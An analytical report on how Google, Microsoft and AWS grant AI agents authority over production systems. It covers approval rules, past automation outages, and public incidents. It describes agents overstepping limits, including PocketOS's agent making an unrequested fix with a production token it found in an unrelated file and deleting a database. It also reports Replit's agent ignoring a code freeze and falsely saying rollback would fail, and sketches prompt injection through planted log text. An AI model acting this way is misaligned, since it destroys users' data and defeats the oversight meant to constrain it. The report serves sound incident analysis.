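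An agent should have no more authority than the person calling it. Many people with different permissions may share one agent, which creates the risk of a confused deputy, a highly privileged program that someone without those privileges can induce to use them. For example, a junior employee might teach the agent a shortcut that it stores in shared memory and later follows while working for an administrator.

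Microsoft sets up the agent's environment according to who is asking, before the model starts to reason. Readers can observe the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators manage the shared settings, and only administrators can approve highly privileged actions or delegate that authority. The role determines which tools the agent has, which memory it can read or write, and which credentials the proxy supplies. The environment may reduce the caller's authority, but the agent may never increase it.

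The engineers write that every change to production currently requires approval, but also that the unfinished risk-scoring layer "already" allows alarm-triggered investigations in which the agent takes low-risk actions alone. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the second may describe a trial, or actions that don't change production.

This uncertainty affects unattended repair more than anything else the agent does. When an alarm triggers the agent at night, no caller's permissions limit it, so the fourth layer offers less protection. Isolation and temporary credentials still control what the agent can reach, but only the third layer, which Microsoft hasn't finished, checks whether a permitted repair is a good idea.

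The other layers have needed repairs as well. For example, an outside server that supplied tools to the agent could expand what those tools did after Microsoft had connected it, and the connection standard provided no way to detect the change. The engineers have closed that gap but say they are still finding others.

### What the products allow at the end of 2026

AWS has moved towards bounded grants over the past year. In December 2025, it advised customers to limit its DevOps Agent, which investigates outages in their cloud accounts, to read-only permissions. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), by late July the agent's code ran in isolated microVMs, each reserved for one investigation and limited to read-only calls.

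On 25 August AWS added "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but the customer must enable those that create or change resources. AWS logs each approval under the name of the person who gave it.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature within three days. To enable it, he registered a role with write permissions and switched on agent actions. AWS's ready-made role permits almost everything except services that manage identities and credentials. In *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), AWS describes the purpose of these permissions as "operator-approved mutations", meaning changes a person has accepted.

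An operator has to approve each write, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for only that operation and those resources, never the whole role. The credentials can cover only actions on AWS's list of supported actions. Even after approval, the agent refuses to delete resources, change the boundaries on its own permissions, or pass a role to another service, since that service might then do things the agent could not.

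Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. First, he removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan, but restoring the rule was not a supported action, so AWS blocked it. In the second test, the system lacked a network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route and restored the application. The firewall test shows a drawback of granting actions one at a time. An agent may be unable to make a repair even when it has a plan, the operator is willing and its role permits the change.

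These are the current rules for the three agents. Google's is an internal tool, while the other two are products.

| Agent | Acts alone | Needs a person's approval | Refuses or hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Investigation, and repairs in minor incidents | Repairs that involve critical operations | Cases outside its safe limits |
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Reads | Writes, unless the customer chooses a mode that acts first | Deletions |
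| AWS DevOps Agent | Reads | Supported writes, once the customer has enabled them | Deletions, changes to permission boundaries, passing on a role |

According to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent documentation*, customers define the guardrails and approval workflows, so two companies can run the same product at different levels of autonomy.

AWS is less strict about actions that don't touch production. According to AWS's *agent guardrail control*, its FinOps Agent, which helps customers manage cloud spending, posts to Slack without approval. A mistaken message is a nuisance but doesn't cause an outage. In a scheduled automation, the agent can also open tickets without further approval, because the customer authorised this when setting up the automation.

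AWS announced a successor, Ops Agent, at its re:Invent conference, which ran from late November into December 2026. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), a software-generated news report, says the new agent is generally available and can help investigate and resolve issues. The report mentions no change to the approval rule, but it is too brief to exclude one. At the same event, Delta Air Lines said its agents work under human supervision. Delta also built a switch that cuts off traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold.

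ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes another announcement from the conference, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. Google already requires this internally so that its records show which agent made a change and agents can't perform actions reserved for people.

### Deployments and tenant data

Most of these grants concern incident repair. For deployments, the published practice is still that a person reviews a change before it is merged. Stephan and Kreuzberger, in *AI-driven software delivery with Kiro, AWS DevOps Agent and Bluebox by Dynatrace*, describe a travel-booking service that fails during a marketing promotion. The AWS agent traces the failures to a database table whose fixed capacity was too small for the traffic. A coding agent then opens a pull request with the new settings, and the team reviews and merges it like any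 other change.

AWS's new bug-finding tool, Project C2, also leaves the change to people. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it uses mathematical proofs to look for flaws, then suggests fixes for developers to implement.

Google's engineers expect this arrangement to change. They argue that people who had to read four to ten times as much code line by line would start approving it reflexively. They want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies instead, before an agent writes the code. Google already requires one agent to write code and a different one to write its tests or review it, so that they don't share the same blind spots. But the engineers say Google must invest in automated rollouts that would judge a release's health at machine speed. Their five levels describe how an agent earns the right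 to repair an incident, but the paper has no equivalent for releasing new code.

Neither Google nor Microsoft describes steps for an agent to earn permission to move data between tenants. Granting actions gradually works when early mistakes are small and reversible, but a company can't undo a mistake that let one customer read another's records.

### The missing error rates

Google and Microsoft built the systems they describe, and neither reports how often its agent's unattended actions were wrong. Google's "thousands of incidents" include runs at more than one level of autonomy, and Google doesn't report in how many of them the agent changed production alone. Its paper gives one example of a correct diagnosis and one of an incorrect diagnosis, too few to show how often either occurs. The faster repairs Google reports come from help with diagnosis, so they aren't evidence about autonomous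 repairs. Microsoft describes four failures without reporting how many tasks the agent completed.

Figures are also missing for how often Google's actuation service stopped a harmful repair, let one through, or delayed a good one by sending it to an engineer. Without them, outsiders can see from the level system that Google has thought carefully about the risks, but they can't tell how large the remaining risk is.

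Supporters can reply that the design is meant to work even when the agent is often wrong. A needless drain does little damage if a separate service has checked the spare capacity. This is a good argument that a single action will do limited damage, provided the checks have no gaps, but Microsoft's engineers admit they keep finding gaps. It is less convincing about total damage, because many small mistakes can add up and each failed repair prolongs an outage.

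Google could probably measure that total cost with a controlled comparison in production, which would count as E4 evidence on Zhao and colleagues' scale. Google says it is large enough to compare its incident practices this way and has already done so for AI-written hypotheses about causes. It could run a similar comparison for minor repairs at L3 and publish the harm as well as the time saved.

AWS proposes to rely on proof instead of error rates. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports on Greenlight, a service announced at re:Invent. Greenlight drafts rules from a company's procedures and other sources, translates them into mathematical form and checks the agent's actions against them. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, says agents checked this way never break their specified rules.

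Such a check could have caught Microsoft's agent when it shut down machines after three of five safety checks, if someone had written the requirement as a rule. It would not catch a repair that follows every rule but is based on a wrong diagnosis. A proof also covers only the rules a company has, and an error in translating a written procedure into mathematics would carry over into the check.

Garman explained the need for Greenlight by calculating how errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 steps, and the errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of making none (0.999^1,000; Garman said about 35%). The figure applies to one long task in which any error spoils the result. Bounded grants avoid much of this problem because an agent that makes a single repair and then checks the outcome has fewer chances to go wrong before someone notices.

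Errors still accumulate across incidents. An agent that makes one unattended repair in each of 1,000 minor incidents would make about one wrong repair at an error rate of 0.1%, and about 50 at a rate of 5%. A company might accept one needless traffic drain, but not 50, in return for hundreds of faster repairs. Neither Google nor Microsoft has published an error rate that would let it make this comparison.

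## The case for holding agents to the same rules as people and scripts

Some engineers think companies should apply the same access rules to people, scripts and AI agents, and so don't need a separate error rate for agents. They argue that if a single caller can destroy a system, its builders have made a mistake, and that banning agents would leave the system just as exposed to a careless engineer.

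Amazon stated the principle in February 2026, while disputing press reports about a December outage involving its coding agent, Kiro. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Its remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which it did not limit to AI tools. In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

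Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply the principle to the tools themselves. They require that Google's infrastructure tools be unable to take down production single-handedly, "regardless of who or what is calling them".

Engineers elsewhere have drawn the same conclusion from other accidents. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, says that such access to production should require peer review, "AI or not". O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* puts much of the blame for one deletion on credentials that gave too much access and had not expired. In *AI didn't delete your database, you did*, a developer recalls deleting the main copy of a company's code by hand. The lead developer reversed the deletion and told their colleague to automate the process.

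But even if a person could make the same mistake as an agent, people may not make it as often. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* grants that a person could have made the same error but points out that an agent did. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon said it saw no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but Amazon sells such tools and gave no figures. The argument about system design is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often mistakes happen. A role that lets its holder delete a live service is dangerous even if few holders would ever do it.

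### Automated repair before language models

Companies gave software write access to production long before they had agents. In 2011 Facebook introduced Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR), a service that grew out of one engineer's scripts for fixing recurring faults.

Facebook explains how FBAR works with the example of a web server whose hard drive fails. The monitoring system raises an alert, and FBAR runs a small program that confirms the drive is bad. FBAR then takes the server out of production without human approval and marks it for a new part. After a technician replaces the drive, FBAR checks the server and puts it back into service, again without approval.

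These repair programs could run commands on a server, control its power and reach its entries in the site-wide configuration database. FBAR managed more than half of Facebook's infrastructure. Two engineers maintained it, and Facebook estimated that it did the work of about 200 full-time administrators. Facebook was still using it nine years after its introduction, with limits on how many servers could be under repair at once (Facebook, 2020).

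Google automated a riskier repair because people were too slow. When the main copy of a database behind its advertising products failed, engineers needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch to another copy, according to Google's book on site reliability engineering. In 2008 the team began moving these databases to Borg, a system that assigns work to machines and often moves a task once or twice a week. To stay within its downtime limit, the team now had to complete each switch in less than 30 seconds, which was impossible if the procedure depended on a person. In 2009 the team finished Decider, a program that switched copies that quickly 95% of the time.

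Google's engineers write that in well-defined cases like this, it makes no sense to have a person press a button called "Allow system to continue to run." A company that required a person's approval for every production change, and applied the rule evenly, would have to put that button back. Defenders of human approval can reply, as they can about Amazon's automatic rollback, that engineers settled the response in advance.

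### Outages that automation caused

Conventional automation has also gone wrong on a large scale. Perot and Schulman (2018) describe two accidents at Google in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*. In the first, an engineer tried to send one rack of machines to be erased, but a faulty query sent every machine in the company's content delivery network. Users' queries slowed down, and engineers spent two days cleaning up. In the second, a data change made a script for retiring old network switches match all the load balancers that handled traffic entering the data centres. The load balancers kept working only because their change in status had not yet reached them.

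Google's answer was a central service that other automation must consult before it acts. A program submits what it wants to affect and what it wants to do, and the service replies yes or no with a reason. Perot and Schulman give an example of each kind of check:

| Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Retire at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers per hour |
| Concurrency limit | Have at most 5% of a data centre's content delivery machines rebooting at once |
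| Sanity check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it |
| Service health | Leave Google's web search alone if its on-call engineer was recently paged |
| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading network switches if recent upgrades broke some |

At a limit of 1% per hour, a script that wrongly listed every load balancer would take about four days to retire them all, which gives people time to notice. One of Google's accidents began with a person's manual request and the other with a script, but the same kind of limit would have contained both. This is good evidence for controls that apply regardless of who or what makes the request. Engineers can override the checks in special cases, but the overrides expire automatically.

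Automated repairs can conflict, just as simultaneous traffic drains can. When Facebook extended automated repair from single servers to whole racks, a replacement server was available for each repair on its own, but several repairs running in parallel could leave a service short of capacity. The company added a check that covers every affected server before work begins. If the check fails, the automation stops and people take over.

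A race of this kind between automated processes caused an outage at AWS in October 2025. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that it also took down the messaging service Signal for hours. The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB relies on DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into the addresses of its machines.

Two kinds of program kept DynamoDB's part of the directory up to date. The DNS Planner regularly wrote a new plan, which listed the load balancers to use and how to divide traffic among them. Three copies of the DNS Enactor, running independently in separate zones, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two of the Enactors, called A and B here, collided:

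1. Enactor A confirmed that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then started updating DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that other software connects to. It had to keep retrying and ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. Enactor B took the newest and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
3. B then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
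4. At the same time, A reached the main regional endpoint and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that result was now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deleted A's old plan, which was by then the plan in force. The endpoint lost all its addresses.
6. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage.

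From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, software could not make new connections to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia through that endpoint. Engineers identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, temporary fixes had let some internal services connect and had repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as old records expired.

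The rest of the recovery took much longer. EC2, which rents virtual machines to customers, keeps a lease on each physical server, and leases had been expiring since the outage began. The system that renews leases had so many to process that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then at 4:14 a.m. restricted incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

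Another automatic safeguard then made the problem worse. Network settings were slow to reach new machines, so health checks failed on healthy load balancers, and automatic failover took capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 a.m. to restore that capacity. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

A rule that applied only to agents would not have prevented this outage. But the outage also weakens any argument that agents should act alone simply because scripts already do. Ordinary software caused the failure, and people who could improvise and change live systems had to end it. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover.

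An agent could act on an outdated check, as Enactor A did. It might confirm that a region has spare capacity, investigate for another ten minutes, and then shift traffic after the capacity is gone. An engineer who approves the agent's request 20 minutes after it arrives can make the same mistake. The tool should therefore repeat the check when it makes the change, no matter who requested the change.

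### Is an agent more like a script or an engineer?

Google's engineers consider consistency in many ways the main value of automating well-defined procedures. A script runs the same commands each time, so a colleague can review it once, and a bug that someone fixes stays fixed. An agent may respond to the same alert with different commands each time, so a reviewer who approves one response learns little about what the agent will do next time.

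Even a script can have new effects when the systems around it change, as the one for retiring switches did. At Google, engineers had left the first disk unused on the machines of a multi-petabyte storage cluster to make the cluster faster. A year later, other automation that treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data wiped the whole cluster, though Google had live copies of the data. A review of a script can therefore go out of date too, but an engineer could have found the bad assumption in the code, whereas no document contains all the choices an agent might make.

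An agent can also reach the same result through several tools. If a company blocks the command that deletes a server, the agent may still delete it through a management interface. Microsoft's engineers have already had to close this kind of gap. Google's central safety service could handle this because it evaluates the intended effect, but only if every tool has to check with it.

The text an agent reads can change what the agent does. If an attacker plants the words "delete the backups" in a log, an agent reading the log may obey them, but a script that counts errors will not. Google's engineers list this kind of attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of using AI in production.

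Supporters of equal treatment reply that engineers have all of these traits. According to Google's book, nobody performs an action hundreds of times in exactly the same way. Engineers also know several ways to get the same result, and what they read can mislead them. In one of the incidents on Amazon's shopping site, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

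Companies manage these weaknesses largely through permissions. Google's engineers, for example, once needed full control of many machines to run most commands. As security threats grew, Google cut their privileges to the minimum their jobs required. It replaced direct logins with small servers that carry out only particular kinds of change and record who asked for each one. Permission to install software on a machine no longer let an engineer read its logs. An agent could work through the same servers under the same limits.

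The reply is right that an agent resembles an engineer more than a script. But permissions only limit what an engineer can do, so companies also rely on training and personal responsibility to guide the engineer's choices. An engineer typing commands can also make only a few mistakes a minute, while an agent can repeat one across hundreds of systems before anyone has read the first alert.

Google does not treat agents and people identically either. It gives agents separate identities, reserves some actions for people, and sets rate limits specific to agents and automatic cut-offs for runaway loops. This fits a weaker version of the view, in which the tools protect production from every caller in the same way but permissions vary by caller. Companies already vary permissions among people, since a new employee rarely has the same access as a senior engineer.

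### What equal treatment allows

Holding agents to the same rules would not let them deploy alone. Amazon's rule that a colleague must review every change would apply to agents too. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists manual changes among the practices to avoid, which also counts against giving an agent direct access to production. Neither PCI DSS nor the same-rules principle establishes whether a second agent may act as the reviewer, though the answer would largely determine how much agents could release by themselves.

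Some automated changes already take effect without anyone reviewing each one, as DynamoDB's DNS plans did. An agent could write such plans on the same terms if separate software rejected dangerous ones, such as a plan that would leave an endpoint with no addresses.

For tenant data, holding agents to the same rules as people and scripts is as strict as a ban, because a well-run service doesn't let its engineers or scripts show one customer's records to another. The history of automated repair offers little reason to relax that rule, since Google's engineers write that their automation mostly manages the life cycle of systems, not the data in them. Rules written for people and scripts may need additions, because they are unlikely to mention an agent's prompts and memory, where two tenants' data can mix.

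Agents get the most freedom in incident repair when they follow the same rules as people and scripts. If a script may already restart a server without approval, an agent may request the same restart under the same limits. Suppose a data centre has 200 content delivery machines and no more than 5% of them may reboot at once. An agent with a wrong diagnosis could take down ten at a time. It might reboot all 200 unnecessarily, but 190 would be running at any moment, and automatic braking could stop it sooner if the reboots did harm.

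The same reasoning doesn't extend to commands an agent writes during an outage. FBAR could run commands on Facebook's servers, but engineers had written its repair programs beforehand. At a company where engineers need a colleague's review before trying something new in production, an agent would need a review too.

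## Do unattended changes by agents fail in new ways?

Giving agents the same rules as people and scripts makes most sense if all three fail in similar ways. A handful of public incidents since July 2025 allow a partial test. In most of them, a person started the task, but the agent changed or deleted something in production before anyone approved that step.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as Friday 24 April. The case is unusually well documented because PocketOS, its hosting provider and an outside critic have all written about it. The company's founder, Crane, gives its side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

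PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. By Crane's account, the deletion happened in four steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
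3. It searched for a token, a key that programs present instead of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and PocketOS lost its recent backups along with the volume. The newest copy it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. Railway later recovered everything, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its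 head of solutions, Abdelwahab.

Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, but Abdelwahab says that Railway also holds off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the delete command made the customer's backups look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS could not reach its backups that weekend.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gives its holder full control. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, went through that process and found that even the narrowest token allows any action within one environment. If that is right, any token that let PocketOS change production domains, as it needed to, could also have deleted production volumes.

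Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command through the API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the volume at once. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and to deleting backups. The Daily WTF doubts that an API should also require confirmation, since few cloud providers do this. It blames PocketOS more, for leaving a key where an agent could read it and for relying on one company for both hosting and backups.

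Abdelwahab now directs agents to a separate connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says an agent can't go rogue through it. That may be true, but the connection wouldn't stop an agent that finds another key on the same machine and calls the API directly, as happened in the April deletion.

### Live databases treated as disposable

An earlier deletion had already made this kind of accident well known. In July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, an online service for building software, deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with it, wrote on X that he had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission. The agent could write directly to the live database, so his instructions were the only safeguard. It told him that a rollback would not restore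 the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

In another case, the agent's user made the first mistake. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup error on his new laptop, the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live network, services and a database with years of course data. AWS support helped him restore the data. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both prepare and execute the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code can be set to ask before it acts, but some programmers turn that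 off to save time.

The most recent deletion, in July 2026, involved a newer model, Claude Opus 5. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian security press, retells a developer's Reddit post, so the account rests on one person's word. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website. He connected the agent directly to the live database and let it explore his code, run commands and fix problems in the site's content and database structure.

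The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, and ran its "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of that structure. For this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from a folder of past changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma emptied the live database.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and their reviews. Two tables vanished completely because the folder of past changes was out of date and didn't include them. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild parts of the site.

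The command's name suggests that it only compares things, so a permission system that sorted commands by name might have classed it as a read and allowed it without approval. To catch the danger, the system would have had to check which database the command was about to empty. Microsoft's unfinished guard is meant to make this kind of check by scoring an action by its target.

Prisma's own engineers see such accidents as faults in the tools. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post published the same day as Antipov's article, argues that developers should be able to hand a database to an agent without risking everything in it. When Prisma detects that an agent is running one of its most destructive commands, it now blocks the command until a person consents. Madden says even that isn't enough, and he promotes a new version in which nobody can start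 such an action. Prisma has a product to sell, but a tool that can't empty a live database would also protect careless engineers.

### Two disputes at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon affected Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of the report. The report started a dispute, in which Amazon argued that the outage could have happened with any tool.

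Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but calls it a coincidence. It says the event affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Decoder also reports the newspaper's claim that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

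The two accounts are more compatible than the public argument suggests. A misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Engineers sometimes rebuild environments on purpose, but neither Amazon's statement nor GeekWire's summary describes the problem Kiro was meant to solve, so outsiders can't judge whether a competent engineer would have done the same.

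The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a different part of Amazon, but this does not establish what the tool did.

The outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 are weaker evidence about agents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave bad advice that an engineer followed, and that none involved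 AI-written code.

Some coverage also cites more than 22,000 user reports, a figure Fortune (2026) takes from the outage tracker Downdetector. The reports were about an outage that Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment", and Fortune doesn't report that an agent made that deployment. If Amazon's account is accurate, none of these incidents was an unattended change by an agent. The internal document suggests that some managers at first saw a larger role for AI, but AI-assisted changes can still be reviewed and released by people.

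### Old weaknesses and new behaviour

The table separates weaknesses that a careless engineer or a faulty script could also have exposed from behaviour that looks more specific to agents.

| Incident | Weakness that a person or script could also expose | Behaviour that may be specific to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Direct write access to the live database | Deletion against repeated instructions, and a false report that rollback would fail |
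| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | A role with too many permissions, and no second approval | Possibly the choice of deletion as a remedy |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | An outdated wiki, and systems that let one team's error spread | None in the change itself, which a person made |
| Grigorev's website, reported March 2026 | A setup error on a laptop, and no check before execution | Nothing clear |
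| PocketOS, April 2026 | A broad token in a readable file, immediate deletion, and backups tied to the volume | An unrequested fix, a search for a credential, and a production deletion during a staging task |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Unrestricted access to the live database | The live database named as the disposable one |

The ordinary weaknesses alone explain how each loss was possible. A delayed deletion would have saved PocketOS's data no matter who sent the command, and a separate test database would have protected the developer using Opus 5. This supports the case for equal treatment, but some of the agents' behaviour has no close equivalent in ordinary software.

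Of these mistakes, confusing production with another environment is the least specific to agents. People also run commands against the wrong system, though Abdelwahab argues that they know what "production" means even when an API treats every environment alike. Scripts can make similar mistakes, as when Google's script for retiring old switches matched live load balancers. But unlike a script, which stays corrected once it is fixed, an agent may make a new assumption in its next session.

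An unrequested fix is harder to match to earlier failures by scripts or engineers. A script can't decide that an unrelated problem needs solving. An engineer can, but few would delete a disk to fix a login problem without first asking what was on it. Abdelwahab attributes the PocketOS deletion to an agent's reliance on its own interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the person wanted. His explanation describes the sequence of events well, but he doesn't test whether this was the cause.

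The search for a credential is the clearest departure from how scripts and staff normally behave. A script uses the key its author gave it, and an engineer who finds a key in an unrelated file usually understands that it was meant for something else. The nearest human parallel is an intruder, who takes whatever keys are within reach. Microsoft's agent did something similar when it obtained its own credential in an early test. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but they came from different companies and products.

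Because of this behaviour, a company needs to count every key an agent can read as one of the agent's permissions, even if nobody assigned it. Many companies have old keys in configuration files and avoid trouble only because employees leave them alone. PocketOS believed it had given its agent a staging task, but the agent could also reach a key to production.

Written instructions also seem to protect less against agents than against employees. PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands, and Lemkin had declared a freeze. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted to a bug in the mode that should have enforced such limits. Agents also don't have to answer to a manager for ignoring a freeze, as engineers do. Crane concludes that a rule in a prompt is only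 advice and that the API and the token system have to enforce it.

The evidence is mixed on what agents do after a mistake. Abdelwahab says they tend to keep going and may make things worse, while a person would stop and ask for help. But Opus 5 stopped within minutes, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The Replit agent also reported its deletion but gave wrong advice about recovery, which could have led a less persistent user to give up on data that still existed.

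### Why a confession explains little

Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented the reply as a confession, and it made headlines.

The Daily WTF objects that a language model's reply is a plausible continuation of the text in front of it, and that the model would confess to killing President Kennedy if asked the right questions. In this case, the text already contained the safety rules, a record of the deletion and a demand for an explanation, so the model was likely to produce a contrite list of broken rules whether or not those rules had influenced its earlier choice.

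The record of commands is better evidence, but it can't show whether the agent "guessed". It can show only that the agent was working on staging, used a token from another file and deleted a production volume. To learn why the agent deleted the volume, an investigator could run the same task many times in a copy of the system, changing one detail at a time. If the deletions stopped when the volume was clearly labelled as production, that would suggest the agent had confused the environments; if not, the cause would lie elsewhere. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such a test.

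At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require agents to log the signals they used, the explanations they considered, their reasons for an action and their confidence in it. The log is written before anyone knows the result, so hindsight can't bias it. But the model still writes the reasons, and they may not be what led to its choice.

Opus 5's admission was useful because it quickly alerted the developer to damage that he could then check for himself. Antipov's explanation is based on how Prisma treats a shadow database, so it would hold even if the agent had apologised for something else.

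### How often it happens

All these cases became public because something went wrong. Successful changes by agents are rarely reported, so these cases can't show how often agents fail. They are probably also a skewed sample of the kinds of failure that occur. A founder who loses a database may post about it the next day, while a large company may say nothing unless employees talk to a newspaper. Small configuration mistakes that an automatic rollback corrects within minutes are unlikely to be reported.

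A larger collection of incidents doesn't establish a rate either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits when companies worry about agents. It also selected the cases because they involved damage. The rate would be 1.9% if they came from 10,000 agent tasks, but about one in 530,000 if they came from 100 million. The collection suggests that the PocketOS incident wasn't a one-off, but a company can't use it to work out which of those rates is closer to its own.

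Critics of Amazon face the same difficulty. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is scathing about the company's statements, but he points out that anecdotes are not data and doesn't think its outages were unusually frequent or severe.

The change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a problem in production and need a rollback or an urgent fix, would help most in answering this question. Google's DORA programme, which surveys software teams every year, has studied how AI affects this rate and related measures. Its 2025 report associated greater use of AI with faster but less stable delivery. That is a reason for caution, but the survey relies on self-reports and covers AI-assisted work in general, most of which people still review.

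Other figures describe the code before anyone deploys it. Nolan cites three:

- CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, examined 470 pull requests in open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code.
- Apiiro, a security company, found roughly ten times as many security issues among developers who used AI as among those who didn't.
- METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding test.

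None of these figures is a change failure rate. Reviewers and tests remove many issues before release, and many of the rest never cause an outage. David Loker of CodeRabbit describes an AI-written change that looked valid but would have brought down his company's production database if released. His team caught it, so it counts as a defect but not a failed deployment. The figures matter more for unattended deployment, where no reviewer reads the code, because more defects would reach the canary stage or customers.

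Even if agents write code as well as people do, they can increase the number of failures by letting a team release more changes. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a week and 5% fail, so it has five failures. If agents let it release 400 changes a week at the same failure rate, it has 20. To stay at five, the team would have to cut its failure rate to 1.25%. A company that compares only failure rates could conclude that nothing had got worse, even though its on-call engineers were handling four times as many failures.

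### Rollback when changes come quickly

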